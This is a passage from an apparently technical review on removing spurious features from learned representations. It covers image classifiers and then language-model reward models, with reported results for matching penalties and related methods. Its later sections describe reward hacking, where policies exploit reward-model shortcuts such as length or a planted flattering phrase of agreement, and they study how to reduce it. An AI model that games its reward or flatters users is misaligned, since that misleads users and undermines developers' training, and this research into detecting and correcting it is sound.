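| SwAV, rotated | 51.4% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2, original | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| DINOv2, rotated | 71.7% | 91.3% |

The invariant representation was far more accurate than the direct classifier on rotated images and somewhat less accurate on the originals. However, the direct classifier trained only on original images, while the invariant network also trained on rotated ones, so the gain reflects both the method and the more varied training images. A probe might also still detect the rotation, despite the high accuracy on rotated images. Applying the method to backgrounds would require a way to change each photograph's background during training.

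Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, instead try to neutralise a spurious feature that nobody has recorded. Their method, NSF, has four steps:

1. Find the examples whose vectors lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. For instance, a waterbird on land may look more like a typical landbird.
2. Average these exceptions and the remaining examples separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages as an unbiased centre for the class.
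3. Learn a scale and shift for each coordinate that bring examples close to their class's centre. Coordinates that carry the background vary within a class, so their scale shrinks towards zero.
4. Retrain the final layer on the transformed vectors, drawing equally from the exceptions and the others.

The first step works only if the spurious feature is strong enough. In Li and colleagues' model, if the background agrees with the bird 95% of the time, the background coordinate must be at least about 5% larger than the bird coordinate. Otherwise, a waterbird on land lies closest to the other waterbirds, so the method finds no exceptions.

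On Waterbirds, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to about 91%. The transformation alone reached 87.9% and balanced sampling alone reached 86.9%, so either step produced most of the gain. The retrained final layer also worked well on the untransformed vectors, which still contained the background, so the layer had evidently learned not to use it.

### When removing a feature does harm

Erasing a feature is risky when the label depends on it in combination with other features. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from those that are necessary but not sufficient for predicting it. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so changing it should not affect the prediction. The word "not" is not enough to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, but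 removing it often changes the correct answer.

Lexical overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common, is another necessary feature. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the two share most of their words. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the first sentence reduces the overlap, and the sentence no longer follows.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on balanced data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. They then removed the feature by repeatedly training a linear probe and projecting out the direction it used. After about 300 rounds, probes could no longer detect lexical overlap well. Accuracy fell sharply on the hardest examples, such as sentence pairs that share many words without one following from the other. When the feature was an irrelevant "!!" at the end of a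 sentence, removing it had little effect on accuracy.

Erasing a necessary feature from a representation may do no harm if the network has already combined it with the others. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent, evenly split conditions is true. Neither condition alone gives any information about the label, so erasing one from the input reduces accuracy to 50%. But a representation that records only the label still allows perfect accuracy, even though neither condition can be recovered from it. The damage in RoBERTa suggests that its representation still held lexical overlap in a form that the classifier needed.

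Balancing the data did not erase lexical overlap from the representation either. A linear probe detected it with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and with 88.3% to 91.5% accuracy after training with three methods that weaken its association with the label. Even the irrelevant "!!" remained detectable with at least 97.7% accuracy.

Removing a feature can also reduce accuracy when the other features determine the label completely. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain why, using linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit it, and training chooses the one with the smallest weights:

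- Without s, the model learns y = 2z₁ and ignores z₂.
- With s, it learns y = z₁ + s. Substituting for s gives 2z₁ + 2z₂, which is exactly right.

If the spurious feature were z₁ − 2z₂ instead, the second model would predict 2z₁ − 2z₂, and its errors would be twice as large as those of the model without s. Removal therefore helps some groups and harms others, depending on how they vary in directions that the training data did not cover. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the label and the spurious feature does not guarantee that removal will help. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. In one of their examples, the weight of the remaining feature rises from 2/3 to 1.

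The test used small neural networks that predicted whether people in CelebA photographs wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute. One model received the photograph and a record of whether the person wore earrings, and the other received only the photograph. Both trained on 1,000 labelled examples.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings record | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
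| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the record lowered average accuracy by one point but raised the worst group's accuracy by 26 points, so whether removal was harmful depends on the goal. The removal was also mild, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs. On a digit task, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model shrank as training data increased.

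Unlabelled data can recover much of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the first model to label 50,000 more photographs, then added these to the training data for a model without the earrings record. That model's average accuracy was 83.2%, and it was right on 58.7% of people who wore only earrings.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the representation already contains the stable feature, the simplest alternative is to keep the representation fixed and retrain only the final layer on balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Waterbirds. Li and colleagues compare this approach with their own in *Let Samples Speak*. The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image tasks and two text tasks. The CelebA task here is to predict hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute.

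| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs the attribute for every training example. Retraining needs the attribute only for a smaller balanced set. On both image tasks, retraining gained at least 20 points without removing anything from the representation.

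The gain on MNLI was much smaller, under seven points, and Group DRO did better there. A new final layer can only use what the representation makes available. In Darbinyan and colleagues' study, training on balanced backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of only 82.9% with a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. The 92.9% in the table comes from a network first trained on the biased Waterbirds photographs. The studies differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that biased training can still improve the representation of the birds themselves.

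The training procedure also matters. Darbinyan and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent can find very different linear classifiers from the optimiser they used, some with higher worst-group accuracy, especially if training stops early. In the medical-image tests described earlier, Le and colleagues found that retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Balanced data may not be enough for necessary features such as lexical overlap. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on balanced sentence pairs with high overlap, it performed poorly on pairs with low overlap, which can require different knowledge.

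Retraining the last layer does not help when the aim is to hide the attribute. In the setting that He and colleagues study, hospitals share X-ray representations and cannot control which final layer a recipient trains. Even if a hospital's own classifier does not use the presence of a chest tube, a recipient can still train a probe to detect the tube from the representation.

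## Does matching remove shortcuts from language models' reward models?

A matching penalty can make a reward model rely less on a known shortcut, but the main tests measure rewards and generated text, so they don't show whether the representation still contains the shortcut. A reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the reward, for a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it to train a chatbot, so a shortcut in the reward can become a pattern in the chatbot's responses.

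### How length and flattery become shortcuts

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, and an annotator has chosen the better response in each pair. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

Here r(x, a) is the reward for response a to prompt x. Training raises the probability of the annotators' actual choices. A second model, the policy, then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that maximise

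average reward − β · KL(policy, reference model)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's responses differ from those of a reference model, which is usually the policy's starting point.

Annotators may choose longer responses because they look more thorough, or responses that agree with them because agreement is pleasant. The reward model can then learn to reward length or agreement for its own sake. Here the annotator's choice is the label, and length or agreement is the attribute.

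A small error of this kind does more damage here than in a classifier, because training the policy is in effect a search for responses with high rewards. Suppose the reward is quality plus half the length, where quality and length are independent standard normal variables. This reward still ranks 85% of pairs correctly by quality. But the highest-reward response out of 64 to the same prompt is on average about one standard deviation longer than a typical one, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

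### The causal reward model

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. Its causal graph has four variables: the spurious factor Z, the prompt and response T, the true reward R and the annotator's choice L. T determines R, which influences L. A separate arrow from Z to L represents annotators' bias, such as a preference for long answers.

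The reward should depend only on the part of the text that Z does not influence. In the graph, this part is independent of Z, so such a reward must be independent of Z too. This condition, marginal matching, is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, as in the earlier theorem.

Length takes too many values for a comparison of every pair, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into M bins and minimise

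preference loss + λ · sum over bins m and m′ of MMD( P(r | bin m), P(r | bin m′) )

The penalty sums over pairs of bins instead of averaging, so its size at a given λ depends on the number of bins. Ten bins form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, which can make the penalty almost ten times as large at the same λ. More bins also leave fewer responses in each. In the length experiment, a batch held 128 pairs of responses, so thirty bins would hold fewer than nine responses each.

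The conditional version computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues added it because, in practice, people usually care whether a model can generate the chosen responses. They do not derive it from their graph.

All four experiments start from Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Except where noted, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on chosen responses, then trained reward models with and without the penalty, and finally trained policies on those rewards.

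### A planted phrase of agreement

The flattery experiment used 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and adds that they are unsure. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response with probability 80% and in front of the rejected one with probability 20%. They mixed these examples with general dialogue data for the initial fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty, averaged over three runs.

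The design of the experiment favours the conditional version. The researchers added the phrase based on which response was chosen, so the label influenced the text, whereas in their causal graph the text influences the label. About 80% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it. As with birds and backgrounds, the marginal version would therefore penalise a reward that depended only on correctness, while the conditional version would not.

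These percentages understate how often the phrase appeared, because a prompt counts only if all 50 responses contain it. If a policy used the phrase in 97% of its responses, independently each time, all 50 would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The conditional result of 19.78% is compatible with the phrase appearing in 20% to 98% of all responses. The ranking of the three methods is informative, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

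The test also covers only a narrow form of flattery. The user's suggestion is always correct, and the agreement always uses the same phrase. A policy could stop using that phrase and still endorse users' mistakes in different words.

### Length

For the length experiment, Wang and colleagues used the Alpaca data, a collection of instructions with preferred and rejected responses. They tried three numbers of bins, five values of λ and four weights on the KL term, which makes 60 combinations. The baseline was an ordinary reward model with an explicit deduction for length during reinforcement learning, in 56 combinations of settings. They scored each policy against the initial fine-tuned model:

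score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

Both versions of the penalty produced higher smoothed score curves than the baseline. The causal reward models also had a better Pareto front (the set of runs that no other run beats on every measure). The comparison is demanding because the baseline already corrected for length and had been thoroughly tuned.

Wang and colleagues also examined the rewards directly by sampling 50 responses per prompt, ranking them by reward and computing the average length at each rank. As λ increased, shorter responses moved up the ranking, which the researchers interpret as less bias towards length. However, removing the bias should make average length the same at every rank, and a ranking that put short responses first would have a new bias.

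A reward can also incur zero penalty and still favour longer responses to every prompt. The preference loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves it unchanged. Suppose a response's length is p + d, where p is the typical length for its prompt and d is the response's difference from it. If p and d are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the reward d − p is independent of length, and the MMD between rewards in any two length bins is zero. But p is fixed for a given prompt, so a policy would still increase its reward by writing more.

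This loophole matters most for attributes that depend partly on the prompt, such as length. It matters less for a phrase that researchers add at random. Comparing responses only with others to the same prompt would close the loophole, but the penalty as stated pools responses to all prompts.

Making rewards independent of length can also remove useful information, because good answers sometimes need to be long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that rewards rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model. It concludes that part of the correlation reflects real informativeness. Suppose 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are complete. If a verdict of "complete" is independent of length, its error rates on long and short answers must sum to at least 60%. Conditional matching does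 not fully solve the problem, because completeness can still vary with length among the chosen responses if annotators choose for several reasons.

### Concepts in reviews

Wang and colleagues next turned sentiment classification into a preference task. Each prompt contains a review and asks whether it is positive or negative, with the correct answer as the chosen response and the wrong answer as the rejected one. In each of three datasets, they filtered the training reviews so that all positive ones involved a particular concept, such as food in Yelp restaurant reviews.

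They then tested the models on three concepts per dataset, which for Yelp were price, service and food. For each concept, they measured accuracy separately on reviews with and without it. A third measure, Bias@C, is positive if the concept pushes predictions towards "positive" and negative if it pushes them the other way. The table shows averages over the three concepts in each dataset, using the absolute value of the bias.

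| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy with concept | Accuracy without it | Size of Bias@C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 70.1% | 69.0% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Marginal | 97.7% | 97.2% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 73.9% | 74.4% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Marginal | 88.0% | 87.9% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional | 57.6% | 60.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Ordinary | 67.0% | 59.5% | 9.9 |
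| Amazon shoes | Marginal | 65.3% | 58.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon shoes | Conditional | 82.4% | 84.2% | 1.8 |

The conditional version had the lowest average bias on every dataset. But on the IMDB film reviews, it was about 15 points less accurate than the ordinary model and not much better than guessing. Its low bias there means little, because random guessing would produce no bias. The marginal version reduced IMDB bias less and raised accuracy by about 14 points. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trade-off to future work.

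The large gains on Yelp are also hard to attribute to matching, because the penalty can be zero even for a reward model that depends only on whether a review mentions food. Such a model could give "positive" a reward of 1 and "negative" a reward of 0 when the review mentions food, and reverse the rewards when it does not. Every review appears with both answers, so reviews with and without food each receive equal numbers of ones and zeros. If the penalty compares these two groups, the marginal penalty is exactly zero. The conditional penalty is also zero if mentioning food predicts sentiment perfectly in the training data.

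Neither penalty, therefore, directly trains the model to drop a perfect concept shortcut. The penalties may have helped indirectly by changing how training proceeded. On Yelp, the ordinary model reached about 70% accuracy while both penalised models reached at least 97%, which suggests that the ordinary model had problems beyond the food shortcut.

### Discrimination

The last experiment used 35,567 human preference examples containing demographic words. Wang and colleagues sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender categories and five racial categories. The bins are noisy because the demographic words include "old", "white" and "black", which often describe things other than people.

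They tested the policies on questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. Explicit questions state a person's age, race and gender, while implicit ones state the age and give a name that suggests race and gender. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each demographic attribute changed the decision. The table gives average coefficients, where lower means less discrimination.

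| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuned model | 0.007 | 0.334 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

This time the marginal version did best overall. The averages don't show that the conditional version raised the implicit coefficient for gender from 0.181 to 0.264, though it lowered the one for age from 0.261 to 0.060. GPT-4o judged the policies' responses to be about equal in general quality to those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward.

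### Rewards or representations?

It is not entirely clear whether the penalty matches distributions of representations or of rewards. Wang and colleagues define f(T) as the latent representation of the prompt and response and write that the penalty makes f(T) independent of Z. But the loss they state compares distributions of the reward r, which is a single number.

The difference matters for erasure because a typical reward model computes r from φ(X) with one linear layer, so a penalty on r constrains only the direction in φ(X) that this layer uses. Length could remain fully recoverable from the other directions, much as background survived in image classifiers that no longer used it. Wang and colleagues do not report probing the representation, so their experiments provide evidence about policies and rewards but not about erasure.

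They also give a version for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This version applies the same penalty to the policy's implicit reward, but their experiments do not include it.

### Later tests of the penalty

Papers proposing rival methods have since used the causal reward model as a baseline. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an MMD penalty on seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In one test, they treated length as the known shortcut in mathematical solutions. In the other, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then to 30% of each at test time.

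The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response received the higher reward. "Familiar" test data come from the same sources as the training data. ODIN is an earlier method that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part. CausalRM is Yang and colleagues' method.

| Method | Length, familiar | Length, new | Phrase, familiar | Phrase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
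| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

The MMD penalty helped in all four columns, most clearly with the planted phrase. On familiar data, an ordinary model scored 70.6% without the planted phrase, so the penalty recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss the phrase caused. With length, the gain was about a point. Yang and colleagues also grouped solutions by length and measured how much the average normalised reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.09 with the MMD penalty, 0.12 with ODIN and 0.03 with CausalRM. The ordinary models in this test favoured shorter solutions, so the direction of a length bias depends on the task.

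CausalRM splits the representation in two and computes the reward from only one part. An adversary tries to predict the annotators' preferences from the other part, and the encoder learns to make it fail. This adversary keeps information about preferences out of the part not used for the reward but, unlike a domain classifier, does not keep length out of the part that is used. A separate term limits how much information each part can hold, and removing either this term or the adversary worsened the results.

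Accuracy on pairs is an incomplete test of a reward model, as another result from the same study shows. InfoRM, which limits the information in the representation, was nearly as accurate as the ordinary reward model on new mathematical problems (82.5% against 83.0%). Yet policies trained on its rewards solved only 49.9% of such problems, compared with 83.1% for policies trained on the ordinary reward and 80.0% before reinforcement learning. The comparison with the MMD penalty covers only reward models, so it does not show what a policy would have learned from the matched rewards.

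Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues had found smaller benefits in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). They trained small reward models on BERT text representations and varied how often the shortcut agreed with the correct answer at test time. Their flattery data included users who suggested wrong answers. The table gives accuracy at the least favourable level of agreement.

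| Method | Flattery | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Causal reward model | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

The causal reward model gained seven points on flattery and only three on concepts, even though Ng and colleagues chose the λ that gave it the best results. In their concept data, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, so the concept predicted the training labels perfectly. Neither version of the penalty penalises the shortcut in this case, and an accuracy of 34%, well below chance, suggests that the model still relied on it.

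Their own method, CARD, applies a penalty to the representation itself. An encoder turns BERT's output into two sets of latent variables, and a decoder has to reconstruct the text from both. The loss penalizes dependence between the first set and the recorded attribute, using HSIC, the kernel measure described earlier. The reward model receives only the first set. Ng and colleagues prove that this set can capture all latent variables independent of the attribute, provided changes in the attribute affect every event involving the remaining latent variables.

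The separation was only partial in practice. A reward model trained only on the supposedly spurious latents reached 53% in the worst case on concepts, compared with 60% for one trained on the bias-free latents. The definition of "bias-free" also shares a drawback with marginal matching. In the flattery data, the planted phrase accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones, so a latent variable that fully encoded correctness would depend on the phrase and would not count as bias-free.

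These tests of MMD penalties used BERT or models with seven or eight billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter version of CausalRM. On average, it correctly ranked 87.5% of pairs from new mathematical problems, compared with 85.6% for the seven-billion-parameter version. But the experiment did not include an MMD model or an ordinary reward model with 72 billion parameters, so it does not show whether larger models need the penalty less or benefit from it more.

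### Response pairs that differ in a chosen way

A developer can also edit the text, which is difficult with X-rays. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to create new training pairs. Their method, Crome, has two parts:

- **Pairs with a known winner.** The language model lists qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of them. The better version is the chosen response.
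- **Pairs with a tie.** Two responses appear under an unrelated question that neither of them answers. The loss is lowest when both get the same reward.

The developer does not need to name any shortcut. If a clearer rewrite is also longer, a pair that compares it with the original could teach the model to reward length. A second kind of pair places the same two texts under an unrelated question, where the extra length should earn no reward.

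Each tie applies to one pair of responses to one prompt, whereas a matching penalty compares whole distributions. Adding the same amount to both rewards cannot satisfy a tie, so the loophole with prompt lengths disappears. However, the ties still allow a reward equal to relevance multiplied by length, which would be zero for both off-topic responses but would favour longer answers to real questions.

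Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. With a Gemma-2-9B reward model that judges two responses together, accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM (an earlier augmentation method) and 87.8% with Crome. With Bradley–Terry rewards, Crome's gain over ordinary training was similar, from 79.1% to 85.5%, but RRM did better than Crome on difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%).

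Crome was also more robust when the researchers changed responses without changing their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With Gemma-2-9B, it beat the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 32 responses to a prompt. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice for 45% of prompts and the ordinary model's for 22%, with ties on the rest.

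Part of the gain may come from information about answer quality transferred from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rewriting model, rather than from removing shortcuts. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs, accuracy on RewardBench was still 85.2%, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training. None of these results include an MMD penalty, so they do not show which approach works better.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses rewrites as a test instead. It compares the rewards for responses with equivalent content but different lengths, and reports that length does not affect the rewards from its regularised models, while staying on topic affects them more strongly. Length therefore comes close to meeting the definition of an unused attribute in these models. The same test would suit models trained with a matching penalty.

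### Shortcuts that nobody has recorded

Both versions of the MMD penalty need the attribute's value for every response, which is easy to get for length but impossible for a shortcut that nobody has noticed. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found many such shortcuts in multimodal reward models, which judge responses to questions about images. They trained models based on InternVL2-8B, each on one of three datasets. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on test data from the training dataset but only 68.1% on the other two.

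The models could often judge the text without the picture. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points if the training and test data came from the same dataset. Length was part of the explanation, although its association with the label varied. The chosen response was longer in 67.8% of pairs in one dataset and 31.5% in another. But text-only models remained highly accurate on test sets balanced for length, so even a perfect correction for length would have left other shortcuts in place. In one dataset, for example, a program had created the rejected responses by adding false details to good answers, which left recognisable traces in the wording.

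Their remedy is a form of reweighting. They train a text-only model alongside the full one and give each training example the weight

text-only loss / (text-only loss + full model's loss)

If the text-only loss is 2.0 and the full model's loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that cannot be judged from the text alone. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within each dataset fell slightly to 90.2%. The method does not penalise differences between distributions or remove anything from the representation. It works only because removing the image is a simple way to isolate the shortcut.

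### Correcting one bias at a time

Length and flattery may be hard to treat as separate attributes. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that responses exploiting the two biases occupy nearly the same regions of a reward model's representation space. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also worked on the other, and optimising a policy to exploit one bias also increased the other. But in another study the paper cites, training a model to be warmer increased flattery while shortening its responses from 877 to 734 characters on average. The paper argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation towards others.

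Even the bias being corrected can return on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a probe for length to adjust the rewards of trained reward models. On RewardBench 2, which was new to the probe, the rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the adjustment for an 8B Llama-based model and stayed at about 0.30 for a Qwen-based model of the same size. A matching penalty works differently, but it also learns the relation between length and reward from one set of responses, and that relation can change in another.
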